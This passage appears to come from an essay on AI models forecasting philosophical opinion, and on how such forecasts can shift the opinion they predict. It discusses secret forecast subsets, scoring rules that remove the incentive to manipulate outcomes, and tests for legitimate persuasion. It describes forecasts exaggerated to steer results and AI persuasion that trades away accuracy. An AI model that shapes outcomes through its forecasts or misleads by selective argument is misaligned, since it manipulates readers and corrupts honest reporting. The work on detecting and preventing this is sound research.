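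Keeping a random subset of the forecasts secret would solve part of this. Suppose a developer makes forecasts on 100 questions, publishes a random 50, and keeps the rest secret until the next survey. The developer trains only on the secret forecasts and estimates b by comparing the two groups. If published forecasts of 60% are followed by 6 points more support than secret forecasts of 60%, b is about 0.6, because those forecasts were 10 points above an even split. If support on individual questions otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the comparison has a standard error of 4 × √(2/50) = 0.8 points, so the developer would easily detect a 6-point effect but could miss a 1-point effect that builds up over decades. The public also loses half of the forecasts, and anyone curious about a secret one can ask another company's AI.

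A panel of philosophers who agree to avoid AI would provide a comparison group. They would have to avoid it for years, and they would still read some journal articles that contain AI text. Volunteers might also dislike AI more than their colleagues do, which would bias their answers about machine consciousness. And if an AI discovered a good new argument, the panel would hear it later than other philosophers.

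Better scoring rules can remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating outcomes, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, some scoring rules make the forecast with the best expected score as close as we like to a self-confirming one.

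For instance, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and give the model a score (higher is better) of

e^(Kf) × (1 + K(y − f))

This rule is proper for any positive K, and a large K makes the penalty for an inaccurate forecast outweigh the gain from influencing the event. With K = 50 and b = 0.6, the model does best by announcing 0.655, which makes the true chance 0.643. Under the Brier score, it would announce 1.0, and the true chance would be 0.85. But scores grow enormously with f (e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹), so errors on unlikely events would have almost no effect on training.

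Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no rule can give the same guarantee when there are more than two possible outcomes. A single forecast of whether virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism will be the most popular ethical theory would therefore lack that guarantee. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each theory may not help, because a forecast about one theory can affect support for the others.

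Even a perfect rule of this kind only ensures that the forecast is honest. When b is 0.9, the honest forecast is that everyone will accept the view, and publishing that forecast makes it come true. A developer who worries about bandwagons needs to reduce b, for example by publishing the arguments but not the percentages.

### Where legitimate influence ends

Arguments are supposed to change opinion. If a model in 1935 had published Church's counterexample along with a forecast that positivism would decline, philosophers who read it and gave up the positivist criterion of meaning would have had a good reason to do so. It would be strange to penalise the model for that, or to keep the argument from a panel. Philosophers often influence one another this way, and some of them also predict that their own side will win.

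A forecast given without arguments can also be a reason to change one's mind, since later opinion can be evidence of what is true. But it is weak evidence if it mostly summarises what philosophers already think. If a philosopher defers to such a forecast and their new opinion goes into next year's forecast, that forecast starts to count the same evidence twice, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes.

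An AI can mislead people with arguments, either by inventing facts or by selecting true statements that favour one side. So it isn't enough to count influence through arguments as legitimate and all other influence as illegitimate. Lyu and colleagues' two models both gave arguments, and each moved people towards the theory it had been told to defend. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

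Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging the process of persuasion instead of its direction. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. They compared the effects of AI conversations with those of four earlier polls on the same 65 proposals and found that average opinion tended to move in similar ways. However, deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on American political questions, while the AI conversations did not. They also say that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same shifts by worse means.

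A reasonable standard for an AI's influence on philosophical opinion is that its argument should still convince readers who know an AI produced it and have seen the best objections, but haven't been told which view is expected to win. A developer can test this with four randomly assigned panels. One sees the arguments on both sides, one sees only the forecast, one sees the arguments and the forecast, and one sees neither. If support for a view is 50% with neither, 51% with the arguments alone and 58% with the forecast alone, the forecast is mostly leading people to side with the expected winner. If the arguments alone raise support to 58% and the forecast adds nothing, the model has probably given people reasons to consider, though they could all still be wrong.
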